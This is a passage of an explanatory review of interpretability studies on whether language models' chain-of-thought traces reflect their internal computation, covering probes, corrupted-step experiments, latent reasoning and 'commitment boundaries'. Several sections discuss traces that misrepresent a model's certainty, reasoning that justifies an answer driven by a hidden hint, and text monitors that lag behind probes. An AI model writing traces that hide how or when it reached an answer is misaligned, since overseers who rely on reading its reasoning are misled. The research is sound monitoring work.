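This is good evidence against the kind of post-hoc reasoning in which the model stores the answer while reading the problem and retrieves it at the end. It leaves open whether hidden states in the prompt shape what the model writes in the chain, a question that Kudo and colleagues explicitly set aside. The model also learns from the solved examples to copy out each equation before solving it, so it never has to attend far back in the text. Without a prescribed format, a model might rely more on the prompt.

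### Damaging one written step

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports an experiment that changed the text instead of the hidden states. The researchers corrupted one step of a correct trace, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They used three models and 100 problems from each of three tasks:

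- In bracket matching, "stack depth is 2" became "stack depth is 1". The stack depth is the number of brackets still open.
- In PrOntoQA, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" became "No wumpus is a zumpus".
- In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, "15 × 2 = 30" became "15 × 2 = 32".

Their measure, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), starts from the margin $m$ between the score $\ell$ of the best correct token and that of the best other token:

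$$m = \frac{\ell_{\text{correct}} - \ell_{\text{other}}}{S}, \qquad \text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If corrupting a step cuts the margin from 6 to 1.5, NLDD is 75. If the margin rises to 9, NLDD is −50, meaning the corrupted trace made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The constant $S$, the typical spread of a model's token scores, has no effect on NLDD because it divides both margins and cancels out. The researchers include it to make models comparable, but the division by the clean margin is what does this. That division also makes NLDD scores volatile when the clean margin is small.

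| Model | Brackets: accuracy, NLDD | PrOntoQA: accuracy, NLDD | GSM8K: accuracy, NLDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4%, 3.0 | 100%, 20.6 | 100%, 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 47.2%, 9.5 | 100%, 84.3 | 100%, 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0%, 12.5 | 99%, −52.5 | 100%, 61.5 |

All three models depended heavily on the arithmetic steps. Gemma was almost always right on PrOntoQA, but did better with damaged reasoning. The researchers conclude that Gemma already had the answer and that the trace distracted it. Alternatively, a sentence beginning with "No" may push the model toward "False", the correct answer in the paper's example.

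The paper's broadest claim is that models have a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the chain, beyond which further steps contribute little or even do harm. The researchers define the horizon as the step with the highest average NLDD, excluding the first step. Later steps necessarily score lower than this maximum, so the definition guarantees some decline.

The reported positions don't fit the range well either:

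| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps that could be useless.

Deleting the rest of the trace also makes the scores ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge. A low score for step 10 may mean that the model makes little use of it, or that steps 1 to 9 already contained enough to answer. Kudo and colleagues kept the whole chain in place and found that the answer depended mainly on its last part. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests that the final 15–30% of a trace could be cut, but the scores are weak evidence for this.

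### Correct states and failed tasks

At the end of each step, the same researchers also ran their linear probes for stack depth and type of operation, plus one for the final truth value in PrOntoQA. The depth probe was 82.0% accurate for Gemma, although the model never answered the bracket problems correctly. They call this a "mapping gap", in which the model encodes the correct state but fails to turn it into an answer.

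Such gaps occurred in Brauer and colleagues' experiments with placeholder dots, where DeepSeek V3 often retrieved both numbers but then failed to add them. But the bracket result is weaker evidence than it looks, for three reasons.

In the paper's example, each step ends with the written depth, as in "Seen {, depth 2", so a probe at the end of the step may only be detecting a number the model has just processed.

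The depth also doesn't determine the answer, which is the next closing bracket. The depth is 2 after both "[(" and "([", but the first needs a round bracket next and the second a square one, so Gemma could track depth perfectly and still write the wrong bracket.

Finally, an accuracy of zero is suspicious, since guessing among a few bracket types would sometimes succeed. The models could write at most ten tokens on this task, so answers in the wrong format might explain the zero. The paper also reports an NLDD score for Gemma on this task, even though it restricts NLDD to problems the model answered correctly, so the accuracy and the NLDD score must come from different ways of scoring answers.

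The other probes have similar weaknesses. An arithmetic step usually contains its own operation sign. The three models' probes scored 91.7%, 91.8% and 91.7% on PrOntoQA. Scores this close across different models suggest that much of the accuracy comes from something in the data, such as an uneven split between true and false.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

When a trace contains every intermediate value, a probe can succeed by detecting that text. Liang and Pan avoided this by studying CODI, a method that trains a model to reason in vectors instead of text.

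CODI trains one network in two modes. In teacher mode, it writes out each intermediate value before the answer. In student mode, it produces a fixed number of vectors, here six, feeding each into the next pass, and then answers. Training rewards correct output in both modes and pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer toward the teacher's.

Liang and Pan used a transformer with only three layers. Each problem is a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$, which the model must combine in order:

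$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 3, 20 and 7, the first step computes 3 × 20 + 1 = 61 and subtracts 50, so the intermediate value $s_2$ is 11. The next step computes 11 × 7 + 1 = 78 and subtracts 50 again, so the answer $s_3$ is 28.

In these two-step problems, the logit lens gave the intermediate value $s_2$ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 across the six vectors, and linear probes decoded it almost perfectly. The probes could already detect it at the marker before the first vector, so the model seems to start the calculation before its reasoning phase begins. The last input, $x_3$, is hardly decodable in the vectors. Instead, attention carries it directly to the answer position, where the model combines it with $s_2$.

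To check whether the model uses $s_2$, Liang and Pan took pairs of problems with the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$, and swapped the hidden states at one position. They counted how often the model then gave the other problem's answer. In a separate test on the original problems, they let the answer position attend to only one part of the reasoning phase.

| Position | Other problem's answer after the swap | Accuracy when only this position is available |
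|---|---|---|
| Marker before the vectors | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |

So a probe can still decode $s_2$ at the sixth vector, but the model isn't using it there, since changing it has no effect on the answer. The model can use this information when it has no other source, though. With only the sixth vector available, it answers 28% of problems correctly, compared with 3.8% when the whole reasoning phase is blocked. Normally it can get $s_2$ from the earlier vectors, which would explain why changing it at the sixth has no effect.

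### Which steps the model skips

With three steps, both intermediate values usually appeared in order, although in some training runs only the later one did. With four or more steps, the early values no longer appeared. In a seven-step problem, for example, Liang and Pan could decode only the last two intermediate values, and in others only the last one. The same was true of problems with 31 steps, and varying the number of vectors from 1 to 20 did not produce a longer sequence.

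The model can skip values partly because the arithmetic discards information. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 turns 3, 8 and 13 into 30, so after that step it no longer matters which of them the model started from. With modulus 50, 59% of possible inputs merge values in this way, but with a prime modulus none do, so every difference between earlier values still affects the answer.

Liang and Pan trained three versions of the small transformer on sequences of up to 32 inputs with different moduli. In this table, the share of merging inputs follows from their formula:

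| Modulus | Inputs that merge values | Trained on answers only | CODI | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 43 (prime) | 0% | 5.3% | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 47 (prime) | 0% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 49 | 13% | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 46 | 51% | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 59% | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |
| 48 | 66% | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |

CODI did well only when it could discard a lot of information. With a prime modulus, its accuracy collapsed, and even the last intermediate value could no longer be decoded. The model that wrote out its steps could usually still solve these problems, apart from an unexplained failure at modulus 43. Modulus 46 is hard for CODI even though half the inputs map different values to the same result, probably because nearly all of those inputs merge values only in pairs.

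To check whether this was specific to modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan replaced the multiplications with eight fixed lookup tables over 50 states. When every table mapped different states to different outputs, the last intermediate value again disappeared on long problems.

The skipped values suggest that the model takes a shortcut and keeps only what the last few steps require, but it may still use the early inputs. For example, if the next step multiplies by 10, the model needs only the remainder of the current value after division by 5. A probe for the exact value would fail even if the hidden state contained that remainder. Patching also partly repaired runs in which Liang and Pan had altered an early input, so some information about those inputs reaches the vectors.

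A full sequence of decodable steps also isn't a reliable sign that a model was trained to produce those steps. In the three-layer transformer trained only on answers, each intermediate value in five-step problems became decodable at the next input. In a five-layer version, the sequence was almost absent.

### How written steps change the layers that matter

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without written steps in a larger, 12-layer transformer. They invented 1,000 entities with numerical attributes and asked, for example, which of three entities had the highest value. One copy of the model learned to answer directly, and another learned to write out the values first. Both copies learned the facts about every entity, but the training questions covered only 90% of the entities. The test questions used the other 10%.

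The two copies were similarly accurate on this comparison task, with 91% for direct answers and 96% with written steps. In the direct model, probes could not decode the answer from the early layers, did better in the middle layers, and did best near the output. But in the model with written steps, they decoded the answer well at every layer.

When the chain-of-thought model answers, its written steps have already put the values in its context, so it only has to pick the largest, whereas the direct model must retrieve and compare them within a single pass. An answer that is decodable in an early layer may therefore reflect what the text already contains.

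Pengmei and colleagues also traced which hidden states the answer depended on. In the direct model, these were in layers 1 to 7, below the layers where the answer was easiest to decode. This makes sense if the early layers retrieve the facts and the later layers hold the result. With written steps, no particular states stood out on the comparison and sorting tasks.

Correct steps did not always lead to a correct answer. In one task, the model had to list the entities that met each of two conditions and then name the only one on both lists. On new entities, it wrote the intermediate steps correctly 93% of the time but gave the right answer only 1% of the time, a failure visible in the text without a probe.

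The opposite mismatch appeared during training. For a while, the models learning to compare and sort gave some correct answers with steps that were scored as incorrect. This mismatch later disappeared, but on harder problems it was more frequent and lasted longer. Strict scoring may explain some of it, since a trace with the right steps in the wrong order counted as incorrect.

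## When the final answer becomes readable

Most questions people ask a language model have no list of correct intermediate values to probe for. But nearly every finished trace ends in an answer, so researchers can test how early that answer was decodable. Their results vary widely. Cox and colleagues decoded yes-or-no answers in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 before the reasoning had begun, while in other experiments the answer was not decodable until the last step or two. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions, models and traces studied, and in how researchers define when an answer is settled.

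### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B would finally answer, given only the beginning of a trace:

- An attention probe uses the hidden states up to that point.
- Forced answering closes the reasoning early, inserts the opening of a formatted answer, and records the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D.
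- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gets the question and the text so far, and names the option the model seems to be heading for.

If the probe or the forced answer is much more accurate than the monitor, Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative, meaning that the model could already answer with some confidence but the text doesn't show it.

The size of this gap depends on the monitor's instructions. Its prompt requires it to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early, to avoid solving the question itself, and to treat discussion of an option as neutral unless the wording favours that option. These rules are sensible because Gemini could answer many of the exam questions from its own knowledge, which would close the gap even if the trace revealed nothing.

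But the rules also widen the gap. The probe has to pick an option every time, so it gets about 28% right by guessing, whereas a monitor that abstains presumably gets no credit. Only the probe was trained on labelled traces, so the gap measures its lead over a cautious, untrained reader.

### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, where many questions test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. In R1, probes could predict the answer better than chance while the model was still processing the question. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved at similar rates.

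Two of R1's MMLU traces illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before the model wrote any of this, and it stayed there. On a question about Python, the probe's top answer was at first one that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model noted that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

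To put a number on the contrast, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaged the difference in slope:

| Model and benchmark | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answer vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

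Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% over the trace while the monitor's rises from 30% to 100%. The probe gains 20 points and the monitor gains 70, so the average difference in slope is 0.5, the same as the initial gap. When the curves meet at the end, a high score mostly reflects how far behind the monitor began, and the monitor's abstentions affect the score again. A score near zero shows only that the two accuracies rise together. If the monitor stayed 30 points behind throughout, the score would be zero even though the monitor never caught up with the probe.

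R1's scores differ sharply between the benchmarks. The difference is much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose score on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its score on MMLU-Redux.

Forced answering needs no training and gives nearly the same low early accuracy for R1 on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that the probes' low early accuracy there isn't just due to poor transfer from MMLU-Redux. But R1's early answers to the hard questions weren't pure guesses. At the start of the reasoning, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong 40% of the time, whereas two independent guessers choosing among four options would both be wrong 56% of the time.

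On R1's MMLU traces, linear probes on single tokens reached a macro accuracy of 31.85%, compared with 87.98% for attention probes. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model stores its answer only in the hidden states of certain tokens. They may be right, but they trained the linear probe with settings they had tuned for the attention probe, so 31.85% may understate how well the answer can be read from a single hidden state.

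They also probed four smaller models that had trained on R1's output. Macro accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose with size:

| Model size (parameters) | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 671B (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's macro accuracy | 55% | 64% | 72% | 73% | 88% |

In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models can recall more answers outright, so the same questions are easier for them. The trend fits this explanation, but R1 differs from the smaller models in architecture and training as well as size. The probes also trained unreliably on the 14B model, where most layers gave poor results.

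In the smaller 14B and 32B models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe improved. Interrupting the model there may elicit an answer that fits its current line of argument rather than the one it would eventually give.

### Hesitation and confidence

Reasoning traces often contain phrases like "wait" and "I just realized". These phrases are misleading if the model is already sure of its answer when it writes them. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark these inflection points and sort them into backtracking, realisations and reconsiderations. They called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces.

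R1's highly confident traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in its other traces. That is about two per 100 steps, compared with four or five. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. This is decent evidence that inflection points are associated with uncertainty, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.

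The timing results were mixed. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where the probability of the leading answer changed by 20%, and checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere. On GPQA-Diamond they weren't, and for GPT-OSS the inflection points often seemed to come before the shifts. The pattern also varied substantially with the choice of threshold and window. So hesitant wording gives some idea of the model's confidence over the whole trace, but it's a poor guide to when that confidence shifted.

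### A lens aimed at the end of the trace

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much less foresight. Their method, Tele-Lens, takes a single hidden state and passes it through a small trained network, called an adapter, before applying the model's own unembedding matrix:

$$\tilde{x} = B\,\text{GELU}\big(A\,(x_t^{l} + e_\delta)\big), \qquad P = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\tilde{x}\big)$$

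The matrix $A$ compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers, GELU smoothly pushes negative numbers toward zero, and $B$ expands the result to the original size. Training fits $A$ and $B$ and keeps $W_U$ fixed. The vector $e_\delta$ sets the adapter to predict the token $\delta$ places ahead, and Xu and colleagues drop it when the target is the final answer. Unlike the tuned lens, which predicts the model's next token, Tele-Lens can target the end of the trace.

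They used twelve tasks and rewrote the mathematics problems as multiple-choice questions, so that every possible answer was a single token. The table gives the accuracy of one of their models, Qwen3-32B, with and without reasoning:

| Task | What it tests | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether a digit occurs an even number of times | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| Cycle | Whether a path connects two points | 45.4% | 96.6% |
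| Subsum | Largest sum of non-adjacent numbers | 8.4% | 94.7% |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 49.0% | 97.9% |
| MATH | Competition problems | 39.3% | 97.7% |
| AIME | Harder competition problems | 33.3% | 76.7% |
| MuSR | Deduction from a story | 55.8% | 65.5% |
| Zebra | Logic puzzles | 50.6% | 90.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 78.8% | 91.4% |
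| QuALITY | Reading comprehension | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 63.8% |

Xu and colleagues trained the other model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on these tasks with reinforcement learning, and they treat it as an upper bound on how far ahead a model might plan. Its traces were about an eighth as long as Qwen3-32B's.

On Parity, the model works through the digits one by one. In the specially trained model, Tele-Lens gave the final answer an average probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the fourth-, third- and second-to-last digits, about the same as guessing (0.5). The probability jumped to 0.97 after the last digit and peaked at 0.99 once the count was complete. Qwen3-32B showed a similar jump, from 0.51 to 0.94.

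The jump is sudden partly because of the task. In the paper's example, the model has to count a digit that appears 18 times among 41, so even with a single digit left, the running count barely predicts whether the total will be even. A probe could do better than chance at that point only if the model had counted ahead without writing anything, and there's no sign that it had. This fits the table, where the model's direct answers to Parity are no better than guesses.

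On the knowledge tasks, by contrast, Tele-Lens could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. But these early predictions were less accurate than the model's direct answers on almost every task, and they fell even further short of its answers after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a vague impression of the answer, not the result of a plan.

That conclusion is harder to defend. When the model answers directly, the prompt calls for an answer and every layer can help produce it. The hidden state at the start of a trace is instead used to choose a word like "Okay". If information about the answer is spread over several tokens, as the success of attention probes suggests, any method that uses only one token will miss some of it. The Parity result is easier to defend because the model also fails when it answers directly.

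Tele-Lens also predicted the rest of the trace poorly. In the specially trained model, its top five predictions included the true token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often after that. It could predict the total length of the reasoning on Parity and Subsum, but in those tasks the length depends on how many digits or numbers the question contains.

A different method supports the idea that foresight depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed blocks of hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes for earlier and later text shared, which avoids training a probe to predict a label. Models retained information about distant tokens when the task required it, and otherwise mostly about the next token. The measure averages over a whole dataset, so it can't show when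 the answer becomes readable in any one trace.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in each trace where the answer settles. They tested three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on two mathematics benchmarks, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence in turn, closed the reasoning, added a phrase introducing the final answer, and let the model complete it. They compared each forced answer with the model's answer after the full trace, whether or not that final answer was correct.

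Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence after $i$ sentences, meaning the probability it gives to its top choice for the first token of the answer. With $n$ sentences in the trace, the threshold lies halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after all of it:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

At or below the threshold, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has a *final guess* if the forced answer matches the eventual one, and a *mid-guess* if it doesn't. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest jump in confidence:

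$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Take an invented trace that ends in D, which is also the correct answer. The threshold is 0.635.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | D | B | B | D | D | B | D | D |
| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Guess | none | none | mid | none | final | final | none | final | final |

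The largest jump, 0.42, comes with sentence 4, so that is the boundary. The relapse at sentence 6 is unlike the real traces. Scalena and colleagues report that confidence stayed above the threshold after the boundary in every trace they analysed.

Other definitions would put commitment elsewhere in this trace. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines it as the first point where a forced answer is correct, which is sentence 1. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) defines it as the first point from which every later forced answer is correct, which is sentence 7. On that paper's algorithmic problems, commitment by this stricter definition mostly came near the end of the trace, even when the model could often answer correctly straight from the prompt.

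Even a curve that climbs steadily has a largest jump, so the evidence for a sudden decision is the jump's size, not the existence of a boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so in many traces a single sentence accounted for most of the rise. Traces that passed through mid-guesses first were more than twice as long on average, and different traces of the same problem tended to pass through the same mid-guesses.

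The boundary's position varied most between models. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Gemma's figure for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, needs some caution because 57% of its traces were excluded. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 might.

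### Does the text after the boundary matter?

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer but has little or no influence on it. To test this, they altered a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction, then forced an answer. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they altered numbers before the boundary and deleted everything after it.

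| Share of numbers altered | Answers unchanged, altered after boundary | Answers unchanged, altered before boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the later text also has some influence: altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. Deleting the later text leaves the answer unchanged, so the model doesn't need this text, even though it uses it when it's there.

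The model may just be copying the answer from the end of the trace. The end of a trace often repeats the answer, and AIME answers are whole numbers, so altering a digit there could give the model a wrong number to copy. The change would then affect the model's final answer, but that wouldn't show that the model was still reasoning.

The comparison is also uneven because deleting the later text removes anything that might have repaired the damage to the earlier text, while altering the later text leaves an intact beginning that is enough to produce the answer. Keeping the later text in both conditions would show how much of the 45-point gap comes from the position of the numbers. The experiment covers only one model and one benchmark.

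Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the later text may help the model calibrate its confidence or answer follow-up questions, benefits that forced answering wouldn't detect.

Scalena and colleagues also counted sentences that open with words such as "wait" or "but", which were about equally common before and after the boundary. In Qwen3-14B, for example, roughly 12% of sentences began with "but" on either side. Boppana and colleagues found fewer inflection points in confident traces, but both findings could hold. The monitor Boppana and colleagues used was meant to detect real changes in the reasoning, and many sentences that begin with "but" don't change anything. They also compared different traces, whereas Scalena and colleagues compared parts of the same trace. A model could therefore have fewer inflection points on easy questions and still use these openings as often after it has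 settled on an answer.

### Detecting the boundary and stopping early

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to predict the type of guess from the hidden states at the ends of recent sentences. They trained on MATH-500 and tested on all four benchmarks. They counted a probe as having fired once it predicted a final guess for two sentences in a row.

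| Model | Detected, MATH-500 | Detected, other benchmarks | Fired exactly at the boundary, MATH-500 | Median delay, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 69–97% | 27% | 9% of the trace |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 98–99% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 78–98% | 4% | 19% |

The paper describes detection as firing within two sentences of the boundary, which seems inconsistent with Qwen's median delay of 19% of the trace. In the detailed results, the rates for detection, early firing and never firing add up to about 100%, so detection seems to include firing at any time from the boundary onward. By that definition, a probe that fired only at the last sentence would score 100%. The delays and exact matches are more informative, and suggest that the probes often detect a settled answer well after the model has reached it. The detailed results also list Gemma's detection rate on MATH-500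 as 95%, not 62%.

More impressively, the probe seldom fired too early. At least 41% of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces contained a mid-guess above the threshold, but the probe fired before the boundary in only about 6%. It seems able to tell a temporary guess from a lasting one, although waiting for two sentences in a row would also filter out guesses that last only one sentence.

If a probe can detect that the answer is settled, a system can stop the model there and save the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues did this when their probe reached 95% confidence, and used the probe's own prediction as the answer:

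| Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The 100.8% amounts to about one extra correct answer, so it isn't evidence that stopping early helps. The method also depends on the probe's calibration, and GPT-OSS's probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

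A probe that chooses among options A to D can't answer an open question. For these questions, Scalena and colleagues used the probe to decide when to stop the reasoning, then had the model write the answer. On MATH-500, stopping the first time the probe predicted a final guess let gpt-oss-20b keep 89% of its accuracy and saved 39% of its tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% of its accuracy and saved 26%. Stopping early worked less well on logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% and token use fell by only 6%.

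Xu and colleagues tried to skip the reasoning by letting the model write five tokens, then switching to a direct answer if Tele-Lens's confidence was already above a threshold. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions, and average accuracy over the twelve tasks fell by only 0.03 points. On average, it skipped reasoning on just 2.8% of questions, so the method mostly kept the reasoning when it was necessary.

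### Task difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues attribute early answers mainly to easy questions. Scalena and colleagues find that model family has a stronger effect than task difficulty. The two groups studied different traces, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This makes sense for locating the step that produces the answer, but it removes the cases that Boppana and colleagues found most performative, such as a history question that R1 could answer from memory. Without those cases, difficulty has less room to affect the results. Boppana and colleagues kept the easy questions but compared only two large models from different families, too few to conclude much about how families differ.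 Even so, the two models differed considerably on GPQA-Diamond.

Scalena and colleagues express the boundary as a percentage of the chain's length, which may also exaggerate the effect of model family. If two models both reach an answer after 400 tokens, but one stops at 600 tokens and the other goes on checking until 2,000, their boundaries fall at 67% and 20%. Gemma's early boundary could therefore mean that it settles on an answer quickly or that it writes a lot afterwards. Also reporting the boundary in tokens would help distinguish these possibilities.

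The two studies' results also seem to conflict on GPQA-Diamond, where answers form gradually in Boppana and colleagues' study and suddenly in the other. But Boppana and colleagues averaged over many traces, which can hide sudden jumps.

Whether a model needs its trace to find the answer probably depends on the question's difficulty, and the amount it writes after reaching an answer is probably a habit of the particular model. Testing this would require running several model families on the same questions, including easy ones.

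### Is early commitment unfaithful?

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores a trace's faithfulness as 0 if the model gives the same answer without reasoning and 1 if the answer changes. The paper acknowledges that this tests only whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it had any causal influence, and that a trace full of logical errors can score 1.

There are good reasons to worry about early commitment. R1 wrote that it needed to recall a term while the probe was over 90% confident, which would have misled anyone judging its certainty from the text. The settled answer may also come from a source the text doesn't mention. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) compared traces with and without a hint in the prompt, using forced answering to measure how soon the model reached its final answer. With a hint, the model was often committed from the start, and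 its reasoning could serve to justify an answer it already had. Without one, it usually remained uncertain until later. An answer settled at the first sentence is therefore a reason to look for a hidden influence, although an easy question would produce the same pattern.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a more troubling case, in which a model settles on an answer because of superficial features of the task, without any hint. Its reasoning is often sound sentence by sentence and even mentions the premise that should have changed the answer, but the answer stays the same. A reader of the trace would reasonably assume that the model had taken the premise into account. This is a much worse failure than taking too long over an easy question, though the evidence from hidden states is still preliminary.

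However, continuing to write after reaching an answer may be reasonable. A model that is 95% confident is wrong one time in twenty, and checking could catch some of those errors. Boppana and colleagues say that continuing may be rational if only accuracy matters, and that they don't use "performative" to mean deceptive. R1 lost 3.3% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux when they stopped it at 95% confidence. Some of that loss may come from the probe predicting the wrong option, but some may be errors that further reasoning would have corrected.

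Checks also look less worthwhile in hindsight than they were. If a check finds a mistake and changes the answer, the boundary usually moves to that check or later. The checks left after the boundary are the ones that found nothing wrong, which nobody could have been sure of beforehand. The probe results weaken this argument a little, since the hidden states seem to contain some information about which guesses will last.

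The text after the answer becomes readable may also be an explanation of that answer. *Drop the Act* distinguishes temporal faithfulness (whether the model stops writing once its answer is recoverable) from logical faithfulness (whether the written premises support the answer). A valid proof followed by a long restatement is faithful only in the logical sense, while a short, invalid proof can be faithful only in the temporal sense.

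A model that commits to an answer early can also write it early. Li and colleagues compared how often each model had committed by the middle of the trace with how closely its text matched the internal reading over time. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation was 0.048, effectively zero. Their measure of agreement has its own problems, but the point still holds.

Early commitment alone isn't unfaithful. A model that has settled on B is being faithful if it writes "It's B, but let me check the others", but not if it writes "I have no idea yet". Boppana and colleagues' monitor can't distinguish a trace that claims to be undecided from one that hasn't mentioned a preference, because it outputs "N/A" for both. Probe results are also ambiguous. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* points out that a probe may be detecting an answer the model is about to mention rather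 than one it has chosen. To show that a trace misrepresents when the model settled on its answer, researchers would need to label what the text claims about the model's certainty at each step and compare those labels with a measure of commitment that later text doesn't overturn.

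## Whether an answer probe reads a decision or the next words

Suppose a model is solving a puzzle with five suspects and writes "It can't be Dorn, so it must be Fisk". Just before "Dorn", the hidden state has to contain whatever makes "Dorn" the likely next word. A probe trained to name a suspect might therefore output "Dorn" there, even though the model is ruling Dorn out. Just before "Fisk", the next name is also the final answer, so a probe that detects only the next name will appear to detect a decision.

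In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon measured how accurately a probe could decode the final answer at different distances from where the model first states it in its conclusion. They used traces from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Guessing would be correct about 18% of the time.

| Position relative to the first statement of the answer | 16 tokens before | 4 before | 1 before | 2 after |
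|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18.2% | 39.3% | 85.7% | 38.9% |

The probe's accuracy peaks just before the model writes the answer and falls by more than half within a few tokens. It therefore seems more likely that the probe reads the next words than a decision, which might be expected to stay decodable. But the model could also store its decision at one token and retrieve it later through attention, so the accuracy curve alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

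### Two probes at the same token

Han and colleagues therefore looked at places where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate. They trained two probes of the same design at the token just before the mention, one to predict the next candidate mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

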